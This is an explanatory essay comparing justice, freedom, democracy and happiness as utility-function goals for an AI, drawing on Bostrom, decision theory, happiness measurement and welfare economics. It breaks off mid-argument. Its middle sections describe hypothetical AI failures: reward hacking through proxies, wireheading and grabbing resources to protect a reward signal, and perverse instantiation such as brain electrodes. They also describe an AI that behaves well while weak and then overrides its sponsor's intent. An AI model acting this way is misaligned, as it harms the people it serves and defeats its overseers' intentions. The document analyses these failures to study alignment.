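# Justice, freedom, democracy and ecological balance as goals for an AI, compared with happiness

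## Bostrom's claim about human ideals and utility functions

Value loading is the task of getting an artificial agent to pursue a chosen human value as a final goal, meaning for its own sake. In *Superintelligence*, a book about machines far more capable than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) explained the difficulty by imagining a programmer who wants a future AI to promote happiness. The programmer looks for a rule that gives each possible world a number in proportion to the happiness it contains. The rule has to be in computer code, but no programming language has a built-in term for happiness. Defining happiness through other human concepts, as in "enjoyment of the potentialities inherent in our human nature", doesn't solve the problem, because those concepts need definitions too. The definitions must eventually be written in terms the machine already has, which are mathematical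 operators and addresses that point to the contents of memory registers.

In a bracketed sentence in this passage, Bostrom wrote that "similar issues would arise" if the programmer cared about justice, freedom, glory, human rights, democracy, ecological balance or self-development. He gave no specific argument for any of the seven and went straight back to happiness. His only reason was that human goals in general are complex, and that people overlook this complexity because they handle it without effort, as they do with vision. Finding the pepper jar in the kitchen feels effortless, yet the visual cortex has to reconstruct a three-dimensional scene from a noisy stream of nerve firings. If this is right, justice and democracy would be difficult for the same reason as any other human goal. But the comparison with vision gives no way to tell harder goals from easier ones.

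### Utility functions, rewards and proxies

The programmer needs a rule because a list will not do. In anything much more complicated than tic-tac-toe, Bostrom points out, there are far too many possible states for anyone to go through them one by one and assign each a value. A utility function is a rule that does this job: it takes any outcome, or any whole possible world, and returns a number, higher for better. Since an agent seldom knows exactly what its actions will lead to, it weights each number by the probability of the outcome and adds up the results. In symbols, the expected utility of an action A is

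EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o),

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes o. The agent picks the action for which this total is highest.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows that a ranking of outcomes is not enough to choose between gambles. An agent must choose between two gambles, each decided by a fair coin. The first leads to an outcome with utility 2 or one with utility 4, so its expected utility is 3. The second leads to 0 or 5, which averages 2.5, so the agent takes the first. If the best outcome is raised from 5 to 10, the four outcomes stay in the same order, but the second gamble now averages 5 and the agent switches to it. Knowing that one world is happier or more just than another is therefore of little use to a programmer who doesn't know how large the gap is compared with other gaps.

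Bostrom's phrase "in proportion to" requires slightly more than expected utility does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes three kinds of scale: those on which only the order of the numbers is meaningful, those on which the relative size of the gaps is meaningful too, and those, such as length, on which one thing can also be twice another. Proportions need the third kind, whereas expected utility needs only the second. Adding seven to the score of every world, for example, would not change the agent's choices.

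The word "utility" can mislead newcomers. The classic utilitarians Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick used it for pleasure or happiness, whereas most decision theorists today use it for a measure of what an agent prefers. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020), a paper on the loaded vocabulary of AI research, warns against treating the mathematical sense as the moral one. The formal definition does not favour happiness, so a utility function could in principle score worlds by their justice or democracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a theorem that, for a finite set of options, some utility function fits any ranking that is complete (it compares every pair) and transitive (if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C). But an ideal may not supply such a ranking. The same source questions whether a person must be able to compare a world in which two more people can read with one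 in which two more people reach the age of sixty. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a research review, also lists as difficulties that values are abstract, depend on context and often have no common measure.

Engineers who train agents by trial and error, or reinforcement learning, mostly use something more fine-grained, a reward function, which gives the agent a number at each step. Training pushes the agent to maximize the sum of these numbers, usually with later rewards counting for less. The goal of chess is easy to express this way. In *Reward Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, Van Roy (2025) assigns 1 to a winning position, −1 to a losing one, and 0 to every other.

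Such a reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the present state and action, not on the history before them. That is enough for winning at chess, because the final position shows who has won, but not for an example in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). In that example, a robot on a grid, whose state is just its position, must always move in the same direction. Any direction is acceptable if the robot keeps to it, but a reward based only on the present square and step cannot take into account which way the robot went before. Abel and colleagues proved that no Markovian reward can rank the four acceptable ways of behaving above all the rest. The result counts against an unrestricted form of what they call the reward hypothesis, a background assumption of the field that everything people mean by a goal amounts to maximising the expected sum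 of a single number.

Caution about risk is a second case. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, compare a guaranteed 5 with an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble averages 5.5, so an agent that maximises the expected sum takes it, though a person might well prefer the 5. A utility function over whole outcomes can represent this preference by valuing 11 at less than twice as much as 5, but Skalse and Abate proved that Markovian rewards cannot, in general, do the same. Whether an ideal is "inexpressible" can therefore depend on whether the claim is about utility functions or rewards. Bostrom's passage is about utility functions, which can express more.

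When a programmer cannot write down what is valued, they usually use a measurable proxy. Schools, for example, use exam scores as a proxy for understanding. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, uses this example to illustrate Goodhart's law, which says that an indicator stops being a good measure once people make it their target. In this case, teachers begin to teach to the test. The same happens to artificial agents, and even a small error in the proxy can be enough. Van Roy describes an agent that can reach a highly rewarded goal only through a stepping stone with a reward of −1. Each visit to the goal is followed by a very long period with no reward. Suppose the designer knows that the stepping stone is useful and gives it a twentieth of the goal's value in the proxy. If the period without reward is long enough, the agent maximises the proxy by staying on the stepping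 stone forever. Its true reward is then −1 at every step, which is the lowest average it could get.

A programmer can specify a goal directly, by writing it in code or mathematics, or build a system that learns the goal from evidence, such as the choices people make or the texts they write.

Bostrom's parenthesis about justice and the other ideals is part of a discussion of direct specification, in which he sees two difficulties: deciding which values the AI should have and expressing them in code. A participant in *Superintelligence 20*, an online reading-group discussion of the chapter, distinguished a third task, making the finished formula the machine's actual motivation. This task seems much the same whichever ideal the formula describes, so any differences between happiness and democracy should appear in the other two.

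### Three readings of "similar issues"

On the weakest reading, which is very hard to deny, Bostrom's sentence says that the same obstacle exists for every ideal on the list. Programming languages have no built-in term for "justice" or "happiness", so somebody has to define each in terms the language does have. The philosopher Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, assumes that the passage covers justice, and remarks that philosophers have not agreed on how to paraphrase either notion in other abstract words, let alone in computational ones. He then extends the point to goals that are not ideals, such as making as many paperclips as possible. The programmer would have to decide whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long that could never hold paper, and clips in a computer simulation. If paperclips raise the same issue, the weak reading is true but tells us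 little about justice or freedom in particular. Only extremely simple goals avoid this problem, such as winning at chess or, in Bostrom's own example, calculating the digits of pi. Bostrom judged explicit coding of any plausible human value "hopelessly out of reach", at least where the AI is to act freely in the world.

On a stronger reading of Bostrom's claim, the obstacle is about equally large for each ideal. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that if people valued things exactly in proportion to the pleasure and pain in them, it would be relatively easy to predict how they would value new outcomes. That would give happiness, understood as pleasure, an advantage over an ideal with many unlike parts. But Bostrom warns that "maximise the balance of pleasure over pain" only looks simple, because a program would have to recognise pleasure and pain, and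 doing so reliably might require first solving old problems in the philosophy of mind. Both points may well be correct, since an ideal can have a simple structure but an obscure subject matter, or concern things anyone can observe but combine them in a way nobody can agree on. It is therefore hardly possible to test whether the obstacle is equally large for each ideal until the difficulty has been broken into parts.

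The difficulty may also depend on how the AI is trained. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, doubts what he calls the simple thesis, that engineers can solve the technical side of the problem first and load whatever values they like afterwards. Reinforcement learning maximises a total over time, and so does utilitarianism, which tells people to bring about the greatest happiness. The method may be less suited to a moral view on which people should have *enough* of something, or one that forbids doing certain things to a person whatever the total. Gabriel presents this as likely, not as established. If he is right, Bostrom's main example, happiness, is the ideal that best suits reinforcement learning, and the word "similar" understates the difficulty with some of the others.

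On the third reading, maximising any of these ideals goes wrong in the same way once a programmer has coded it. The book describes such failures at length for happiness and calls them perverse instantiation, meaning an outcome that satisfies the stated goal but defeats what the programmer meant. The bracketed sentence comes in a passage about definitions, so this is probably not its plain meaning. It is still the most important of the three claims, and it does not follow from the other two. Calculating the digits of pi is an easy goal to code, but Bostrom adds that it would suit only people who did not mind what else the machine did in pursuit of it. Conversely, some ideal might resist definition for centuries and yet do little harm when maximised, if it has a maximum.

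### Six questions for any ideal

Testing these readings requires asking the same questions about happiness and every other ideal. Six questions cover the choices that a programmer cannot avoid. The first four concern whether an ideal has a usable definition and how hard that definition is to find, and the last two concern what a maximiser would do with it.

1. Which account of the ideal does the programmer mean? Even "avoid harm" divides people. Heylighen asks whether drugs, junk food and abortion count as harmful, and whether an AI should then refuse to tell a user where to get them. People who endorse the same word may want different programs.

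2. How would a program measure it? The answer has to say what the machine would observe, and it has to yield distances between worlds and not just an order. If the answer is a proxy, one also needs to know where the proxy and the ideal come apart.

3. Who or what has it? The bearer might be a person, an animal, a society, a set of institutions or a stretch of land. Bostrom shows how quickly the boundary becomes a problem when he takes apart the science-fiction rule that a robot may not injure a human being: how does one define "human being", and why leave out sentient animals and digital minds?

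4. How do the separate amounts add up? Suppose two people both rank a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok, and Bangkok above Amsterdam, and suppose they would even accept the same gambles among the three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this does not settle which of them should get Cardiff if the other must go to Bangkok and the aim is the greatest total. Cardiff may be a dream for one of them and the best of a bad lot for the other. An ideal with several components raises the same problem inside a single life or a single country, because someone has to set the weights.

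5. Is it a quantity of which more is always better? The cyberneticist Ross Ashby, whose work Heylighen reports, thought of reaching a goal as keeping many connected variables within desirable limits, and not as pushing one number upwards. A utility function can reward staying within limits, but only if the programmer knows that the ideal has this form and knows where the limits lie.

6. What does the world look like at its maximum? Everyday cases are a poor test of a definition, because a powerful maximiser heads for whichever worlds score highest, and these may resemble nothing that the programmer had in mind when checking the code.

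## Happiness, the original example

Before programmers can measure or maximise happiness, they have to decide what they mean by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) explains that philosophers use the word for two things, a state of mind and a life that goes well for the person living it. Saying that someone is in a happy state of mind only describes their psychology, so even a person who thinks that only fools are happy could say it. Calling someone's life happy in the second sense means judging that they have whatever benefits a person, and people with different values will disagree about which lives qualify.

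### Pleasure, life satisfaction and satisfied desire

Hedonists identify happiness with the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) presents a simple case for this view: agony is bad because of how it feels, and it would be strange if something a person never experienced could affect how well their life went. Life satisfaction theorists identify happiness with a favourable attitude towards one's life as a whole. Desire theorists think a person's life goes well when they get what they want. On the usual version of this theory, what they want only has to happen, even if they never learn of it.

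The same life can score differently on these accounts. Suppose a painter is miserable most days but wholeheartedly affirms her life, because she cares about her work and not about her mood. She most wants her murals to outlast her, but a fire has just destroyed them without her knowledge. A program that measured pleasure would give her life a low score, and one that measured life satisfaction would give it a high score. One that measured satisfied desire would have lowered its score on the day of the fire, although nothing in her mind had changed. In the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its users whatever experiences they like, a user who has always wanted to write a great novel would have plenty of pleasure, but her desire would be unsatisfied because she hasn't written one.

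There may be fewer separate accounts than there seem to be. A working paper from the Happier Lives Institute argues that life satisfaction theories are a kind of desire theory, one that counts only desires about one's life as a whole. But there are also other accounts, such as one that identifies happiness with a person's whole emotional condition. On that account, a deeply distressed person who keeps busy enough to have a mostly pleasant time isn't happy, though a hedonist would say they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the everyday notion may be a "mongrel concept", and that one should choose among the accounts by asking why people care about happiness. This is sensible advice, but following it means the programmer can't settle the definition first and leave the ethics for later.

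### Can surveys rank happiness?

A hedonist might hope to measure pleasure in the brain. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, report an emerging consensus among neuroscientists that pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. In practice, researchers usually ask people to rate their lives. The answers can be unstable, since some studies suggest that people judge their lives on the spot and that the weather or a coin they have just found can sway them. The answers can also be somewhat arbitrary, since someone looking back on a life of ups and downs might reasonably rate it either four or seven out of ten. A cancer patient who has come to value fortitude and gratitude more may be more satisfied with his life than before the diagnosis and still think he is worse off.

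*The sad truth about happiness scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) showed that even if every answer is sincere and stable, it may be impossible to tell which of two groups is happier on average. For example, a survey might offer three answers, "low", "middle" and "high". In a uniform town everybody answers "middle", while in a divided town half the people answer "low" and half "high". To compute an average, a researcher has to turn the answers into numbers, but the survey gives only their order. If the scores are 0, 1 and 3, the uniform town averages 1 and the divided town 1.5. If they are 0, 2 and 3, the uniform town averages 2 and the divided town 1.5, so the ranking is reversed.

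Economists often try to get around this by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve within each group. Bond and Lang point out that this ranks the groups securely only if the two curves have exactly the same spread. Suppose one group has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 2. Replacing each person's happiness h with e^(h/2) stretches the top of the scale but keeps everyone in the same order. For a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, the new average is e^(m/2 + s²/8), which is about 13.8 for the first group and 15.6 for the second, so the second group now has the higher average. Bond and Lang examined nine prominent areas of happiness research and found that the data did not meet the conditions for ranking groups without such assumptions.

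Happiness researchers have several replies. A Happier Lives Institute paper on comparing people's answers objects that Bond and Lang rely on assumptions that there are good reasons to reject. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) proposes comparing medians, because stretching the scale doesn't change who is in the middle of a group. This works for research, but median happiness would be a terrible goal for an AI, which could make almost half the population miserable without lowering the median. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) shows that survey answers can reveal something about what causes happiness even if people's feelings and answers are on different scales. Its author accepts that this doesn't make it possible to rank groups by their average happiness.

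The most thorough reply comes from Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), who asked in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* how unevenly people space the answers. They showed 1,127 people in Britain and the United States a slider for each point on a scale from 0 to 10, and asked them to place the sliders as they had understood the scale when rating their own lives. Kaiser and Lepinteur then scored the unevenness from 0, for equal gaps, to 1, for a scale on which a single gap takes up the whole range. Their preferred estimate of the average was 0.17. Both sets of scores in the example of the two towns come to 0.33 by the same measure, about twice as uneven. The towns also tie when the gaps are equal, so even the slightest unevenness decides between them.

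Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced 73 published papers, with more than 28,000 estimates of how things such as income or unemployment relate to well-being. Relabelling the scale could reverse the direction of about 60% of the estimates, but only about 25% if the relabelling was no more uneven than people's average use of the scale. Such mild relabelling almost never reversed the estimates that the papers based their conclusions on if those estimates were statistically significant at the 5% level. So Bond and Lang's result is mathematically correct, but it undermines much less of the research than it might seem to.

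This is less reassuring for the programmer than for the researcher, because an agent that maximises expected utility constantly has to compare the sizes of effects. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that these relative sizes are fragile even when the directions of the effects are secure. For example, the income needed to make up for unemployment varied a great deal under plausible relabelling. They also set aside whether a six out of ten means the same to two people. Bond and Lang would rather not use a single number. According to Medical Xpress (2019), Lang recommended indicators such as suicide, longevity and environmental degradation, and Bond called a single summary score "a really seductive thing". A utility function is a single summary score, so a programmer who takes their advice still has to decide how to weigh the indicators against each other.

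### Whose happiness, and how much of it

Happiness is easier to specify when the question is who has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* notes that well-being is always good *for* someone, whereas the serenity of a Vermeer is not good for the painting. If happiness is pleasure or life satisfaction, it is also located in minds, so the programmer knows roughly where the program should look. It also has a direction, since more pleasure is better for a person than less, other things being equal. These are advantages even though philosophers disagree about how widely a single account of well-being applies. Most think one account fits every creature whose life can go well or badly, which would include animals and perhaps AI systems. Others want separate accounts for children and adults, or for humans and other animals.

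Adding up happiness within one life is already harder. For Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, the value of a pleasure depended mainly on its intensity and duration. By that measure, a human life of eighty years with 100 units of pleasure a year totals 8,000 units, and an oyster with a hundredth of a unit a year would overtake it after 800,000 years. Many people say they would choose the human life however long the oyster lived. John Stuart Mill could agree with them because he thought some pleasures were so much higher in quality that no amount of others could outweigh them. A program that followed Mill would also need a ranking of pleasures. The order of events may matter too. Some philosophers think a life that starts badly and improves is better than one that starts well and gets worse, even if both contain the same total happiness. A program that only added up the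 moments would score them equally.

Adding up happiness across people raises the question of how many people there should be. (Many people also care how evenly happiness is spread, which is a matter of justice.) Compare a world of 10 people, each with happiness 8, with a world of 100 people, each with happiness 1. The small world has a total of 80 and an average of 8, and the large one has a total of 100 and an average of 1. A programmer who maximises the total gets the large world, and one who maximises the average gets the small one. Which total is higher also depends on where zero is set. If everybody's score is half a point too high, the totals are really 75 and 50, so the small world has the higher total as well as the higher average. To use totals, the programmer therefore needs to know which score marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and nobody can work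 that out from the order of survey answers alone.

Both rules lead to conclusions that most people reject. Under the total rule, for any population of very happy people there is a better one consisting of a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Philosophers call this the Repugnant Conclusion. The average rule is arguably worse, because it can favour adding one person in torment over adding many people whose lives are worth living. With the same 10 people at level 8, adding 1,000 people at level 1 lowers the average to about 1.07, while adding one tormented person at level −60 lowers it only to about 1.82.

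One might hope for a cleverer formula, but the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved several theorems that rule out any fully satisfactory one. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, explains them for AI researchers. The simplest uses four conditions, each of which seems hard to deny. With illustrative numbers, and assuming that levels 1 to 3 all count as very low, they lead in a circle:

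1. Start with 10 people at level 100. Raise them to 101 and add 1,000 people at level 1. This should not make the world worse, because everyone who was there gains and the new lives are worth living.
2. Now give all 1,010 people level 2. If people care about equality at all, some number of badly off people must be large enough to make this at least as good. Suppose 1,000 is enough.
3. Raise all 1,010 people to level 3. This is better, because everyone gains.
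4. But some very happy population should be at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living. Suppose that the original 10 people are such a population. Then the first world is at least as good as the last.

Each world after the first is at least as good as the one before, and the last step is a strict improvement, so the last world must be better than the first, which contradicts the fourth condition. No complete and transitive ranking, and therefore no utility function, can satisfy all four conditions. The total rule breaks the fourth condition, and the average rule breaks the first. Another of Arrhenius's theorems shows that any complete ranking of populations has at least one of six unwelcome implications. These include the Repugnant Conclusion, the preference for adding tormented people, and ranking one population above another of the same size in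 which everybody is happier.

Eckersley concluded that an AI making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a single utility function. He argued that learning the function from human judgments would not help, because the people judging would make the same circle of choices. He preferred a system that could leave some comparisons open or give them probabilities. It cannot leave just one of the four comparisons above open, because accepting the other three would settle it. If it uses probabilities instead, the chances of breaking each of the four conditions must add up to at least 1, because any ranking breaks at least one of them. At least one of those chances must therefore be 25% or more.

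This is a good argument against false confidence, but it leaves open what the agent should do. Hibbard (2015) points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that preferences must be complete and transitive to support the choice of a most preferred outcome. Eckersley suggested that an uncertain agent might do nothing, ask a human or choose at random, but admitted that none was ideal. Another option is to accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, as some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion. The theorem about the four conditions matters only where an AI's choices affect how many people will exist, since total and average happiness always rank outcomes the same way for a fixed population. Eckersley conjectured that happiness has more impossibility theorems than other ideals only because people have studied it mathematically for more than a century. If so, the theorems are a poor reason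 for thinking that happiness is an especially difficult goal.

### From smiles to electrodes

A programmer who had solved all these problems would still face perverse instantiation, which Prinzing, in *Friendly superintelligent AI*, treats as a separate puzzle from expressing happiness in code. IEET, a think tank concerned with new technologies, retells Bostrom's main illustration, which begins with an AI whose goal is to make people smile. Paralysing people's faces into a permanent smile is more efficient than telling them jokes. If the programmer forbids direct interference with facial muscles, the AI can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If the programmer instead tells the AI to make people happy, it can put electrodes in their pleasure centres.

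The beginning and end of this sequence show different problems. People with paralysed faces are not happy, so the AI has only exploited a bad proxy for happiness. But people with electrodes in their brains may really be feeling intense pleasure. If happiness is pleasure, the AI has done exactly what it was supposed to do and better measurement would change nothing, so the example counts against the goal itself.

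Other accounts of happiness have the same problem. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine an AI that maximises the satisfaction of human desires. People's desires are often inconsistent and conflict with other people's, so it might be easier to rewire everybody to want nothing except to lie quietly on the ground. An AI that minimised suffering could painlessly kill everyone. Muehlhauser and Helm do not discuss life satisfaction, but an AI could presumably maximise it by getting people to expect very little of life.

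If the goal covers pleasure in any mind, the AI may not need humans to achieve it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes an AI that fills the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged in the best way to produce pleasure. For efficiency, the AI leaves out every mental faculty that pleasure doesn't require.

Testing might not reveal any of this. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do this best by answering questions helpfully, showing a delightful personality and making money. Its behaviour improves as it becomes more capable, until it works out how to use electrodes. It may understand that the sponsor would not want this, but its goal is the sponsor's happiness, not what the sponsor meant. According to IEET, some critics reply that this assumes a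 particular style of AI that nobody has to build.

A programmer who cannot define happiness might instead reward the AI whenever people seem happy, for example when users approve of its answers. But if the AI's goal is to maximise its future reward, making people happy is only one way to get it. Bostrom describes an agent that takes control of its own reward signal and fixes it at the maximum, which researchers call wireheading. The agent might then seize more and more resources to keep the signal going. This need not make anyone happy, and the same could happen if the reward were meant to stand for justice or democracy.

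Muehlhauser and Helm point out that this is a danger for agents that maximise reward, whereas a utility function can assign value to states of the world. Hibbard similarly proposes that an agent calculate utility from its model of the world and not directly from the signals it receives, so that it avoids deluding itself about its success. To stop it from manipulating the people whose values it serves, Hibbard would have it judge outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at another time. It would then assess the electrodes by the values people had before the operation, when most would presumably have refused it. This may be a good safeguard, but it relies on everything people value, so the AI would no longer be maximising happiness alone.

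### The objection that happiness is not enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligent AI, thinks happiness would be the wrong goal even if a programmer could define it perfectly. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), he recalls a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock, who expected that pills would one day simulate the joy of scientific discovery and be more fun than real science. Yudkowsky accepted that this was possible but said he would never take them. For him, a scientific discovery has its full value only if it is real and brings joy. He also cares whether people become happy through their own efforts or because somebody secretly arranges their lives, even if they could never tell the difference.

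This matters for a maximiser because, if science, love and freedom have no weight of their own in its utility function, it will give up any amount of them for the slightest gain in happiness. People who say they care only about happiness seldom face this choice, because the things they value usually come together. In *Fake Utility Functions* (2007), Yudkowsky makes the same point about any single value, and argues that omitting just one from an otherwise complete list could be disastrous. His example is a superintelligence that gives people everything they want except control over their own lives. It seems right that some omissions would be disastrous, but it doesn't follow that every omission would be.

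In the comments on the essay about the pills, a hedonist using the name Toby agreed that people aim at many things besides happiness, but argued that only happiness makes their lives go well. On this view, Yudkowsky could fight to avoid the pill and still have a better life if someone slipped it into his drink. Toby gave three reasons. First, most things that people want for themselves make them happy, and when people ask themselves whether they would want those things otherwise, the answer is usually no. Those who disagree may have trouble imagining the case without any happiness in it. Second, he thought that a life cannot go better because of something that never affects the person's mind, such as what someone else does behind closed doors. Third, he argued that theories based on preferences count too many of them, including a wish for a Ferrari in the false belief that it is safer. He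 thought that removing all the inappropriate preferences leads back to hedonism.

Another commenter asked Toby whether maximizing total happiness would require putting everyone in vats, or filling the universe with computers that run one blissful program over and over. Toby's distinction allows him to say that such a world might be best even though nobody wants it. Programmers who find such a world unacceptable need to give the AI a different goal, even if they can define happiness well.

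## Justice as fair shares and equal treatment

Total happiness does not depend on who has it. If one person has 20 units and another has none, the total is the same as if each had 10, although most people would call the equal split fairer. A programmer who cares about justice must therefore make the utility function depend on how things are distributed. But people also speak of justice when a court judges everyone by the same standards, or when someone gets what they have earned or keeps what they rightfully own, and a world can be just in one of these senses but not in the others.

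### Formulas for fair shares

Economists have worked out the mathematics of fair shares in most detail. Let x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ be the amounts that n people have of whatever justice should distribute. A rule that turns these amounts into a single score is a social welfare function. The utilitarian one is simply the sum:

W = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

The economist Anthony Atkinson popularised a rule that gives unequal distributions a lower score. The score is the amount that would be exactly as good as the actual distribution if everybody had it, which *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) calls the "equally distributed equivalent" income. The formula is

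M = [(x₁^(1−ε) + … + xₙ^(1−ε)) / n]^(1/(1−ε)).

As *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* explains, one calculates the score by raising each income to a power, averaging the results and converting the average back into income. The number ε, which is zero or more, measures aversion to inequality. At ε = 0 the score is the ordinary average, which ranks distributions the same way as the sum when the number of people is fixed. At ε = 1 the formula would require dividing by zero, so one uses the geometric mean instead.

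Maximin looks only at the person with least:

W = min(x₁, …, xₙ)

Maximin ranks distributions by how well off their worst-off member is. Economists took an interest in it largely because of the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society gives priority to its worst-off members. Leximin refines maximin by breaking ties. It compares the worst-off people first, then the next worst-off, and so on until there is a difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* gives the example of (1, 2, 5), (1, 3, 5) and (1, 3, 6). All three tie under maximin because the worst-off person has 1 in each, but leximin ranks each above the one before.

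Suppose an AI has to choose between a world in which two people have 10 each and a world in which one has 9 and the other 100. The sum favours (9, 100) by 109 to 20. Maximin and leximin favour (10, 10), because 10 is more than 9. Atkinson's rule always gives (10, 10) a score of 10, but its score for (9, 100) depends on ε:

| Aversion to inequality (ε) | Score of (9, 100) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 54.5 |
| 1 | 30.0 |
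| 2 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 10.7 |
| 8 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 9.7 |

The ranking reverses at an ε of about 7.6. When ε is above 1, the equal world ranks higher if (10/9)^(ε−1) + (10/100)^(ε−1) is more than 2. Near the turning point the second term is less than a millionth, so the size of the larger share hardly matters. At ε = 7, a share of only about 14.3 for the richer person would make up for the poorer person's loss of one unit, but at ε = 8 no share would be large enough.

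The number of people matters much more. If one person out of a thousand falls from 10 to 9 while the other 999 rise from 10 to 100, the ranking doesn't reverse until ε reaches about 67. Someone who chose ε = 8 after thinking about two people would therefore accept the one person's loss in the larger case, whereas maximin would still forbid it. The programmer can't tell from the word "justice" which of these results is right.

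### Shares of what?

The formulas also don't specify what the amounts measure. Rawls applied his principle to primary goods, such as income and opportunities, rather than to happiness. Equal shares of these goods can leave people with unusual needs worse off, such as a disabled person who needs twice as much income as others to live equally well. The amounts could instead measure how well each person's life goes, but then the programmer needs an account of well-being, which raises the same problems as happiness.

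When people need several goods, the programmer also has to decide whether to compare people on each good separately or on all their goods together. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ann and Bob have different amounts of two goods, such as income and health. In one world Ann has (1, 1) and Bob has (2, 2). In another Ann has (1, 2) and Bob has (2, 1). In both worlds, one person has 1 and the other has 2 of each good, so the inequality in each good is the same. But in the first world Ann has less of both. Whether this makes the first world worse depends partly on how well having more of one good makes up for having less of the other.

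If the amounts are levels of happiness, maximin has an advantage over the sum because it needs only the order of the levels, provided that a six means the same for everybody. Bond and Lang's stretching of the happiness scale could reverse a comparison of averages, but it can't change who is worst off, or which of two worlds has the happier worst-off person. Atkinson's rule needs much more, including a true zero. At ε = 8 it ranks (10, 10) above (9, 100), but if every amount were 10 higher, it would rank (19, 110) above (20, 20). This is a problem for happiness because, unlike income, it has no clear zero.

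None of these four social welfare functions measures equality alone, which is good because an AI with the sole goal of reducing inequality could succeed by leaving everybody equally destitute. The related levelling-down objection in philosophy is that equality achieved by making some people worse off and nobody better off isn't good in any way. All four functions avoid this problem, because none gives a higher score when somebody loses and nobody gains.

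They do not avoid every disaster. Under maximin, (9, 100) scores 9. If the person with 9 dies and the formula counts only the living, the score rises to 100. The quickest way to raise the score may therefore be to eliminate the worst-off group. A programmer can prevent this by including the dead person's whole life, or the loss of the rest of it, among the amounts. But the programmer must then decide whom the formula covers, which was also one of the hardest questions about happiness.

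### Why leximin has no utility function

Most of these rules are utility functions, since they turn a distribution into a number. Leximin is only a ranking, and no utility function can represent it if the amounts can vary continuously. Such a function would need a separate interval of numbers for each possible smallest share, and there are more possible smallest shares than separate intervals on the number line.

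For two people and any number t between 1 and 2, leximin ranks (t, 4) above (t, 3), because the worse-off person has the same in both and the other person has more. A utility function would have to give (t, 4) a higher number than (t, 3), which leaves a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different values of t cannot overlap, because if s is even slightly larger than t, leximin ranks (s, 3) above (t, 4). Every gap contains at least one fraction, so there would have to be a separate fraction for every number between 1 and 2. This is impossible because there are more numbers between 1 and 2 than there are fractions, as Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century.

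No utility function can express leximin when amounts can vary continuously, but this should matter little to a programmer. If the amounts are whole numbers from 0 to 100, then 101 times the smaller amount plus the larger amount reproduces leximin for two people. Computers store numbers with finite precision, so some such formula always exists in principle.

Risk is a more serious problem, because a ranking alone cannot settle a choice between gambles. With the formula just given, the AI would reject a certain (10, 10), which scores 1,020, for a coin toss between (0, 0) and (21, 21), which averages 1,071. If the programmer used the square root of the same score, the AI would refuse the toss, since 31.9 is more than 23.1. Both versions rank every certain distribution in the same way, yet only one of them would gamble with the livelihood of everyone. Maximin has the same problem, although its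 formula looks complete. (Markovian rewards are more limited still, and Skalse and Abate proved that they cannot express maximin except in special cases.)

### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

The economist John Harsanyi thought that risk could settle which formula is right. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) proved a theorem from three assumptions. The first is that what is good for each person under risk follows expected utility theory, and the second is that what is good overall does too. The third is that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better for somebody. Together, these assumptions imply that the overall value of a world is the sum of individual utilities, measured on suitable scales.

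The central step is surprisingly short. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain it with fruit, but any prizes will do. Suppose that Ann and Bob each either get a prize or do not, and compare two ways of using a coin. In one, both get their prizes on heads and neither does on tails. In the other, only Ann gets hers on heads and only Bob gets his on tails. Ann has an even chance either way, and so does Bob, so the two gambles are equally good for each of them and therefore equally good overall. Expected utility theory makes the value of a gamble the average of its possible results, so

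½ V(both) + ½ V(neither) = ½ V(only Ann) + ½ V(only Bob).

If the value of neither getting a prize is zero, the value of both getting one must be the sum of the values of each getting one alone.

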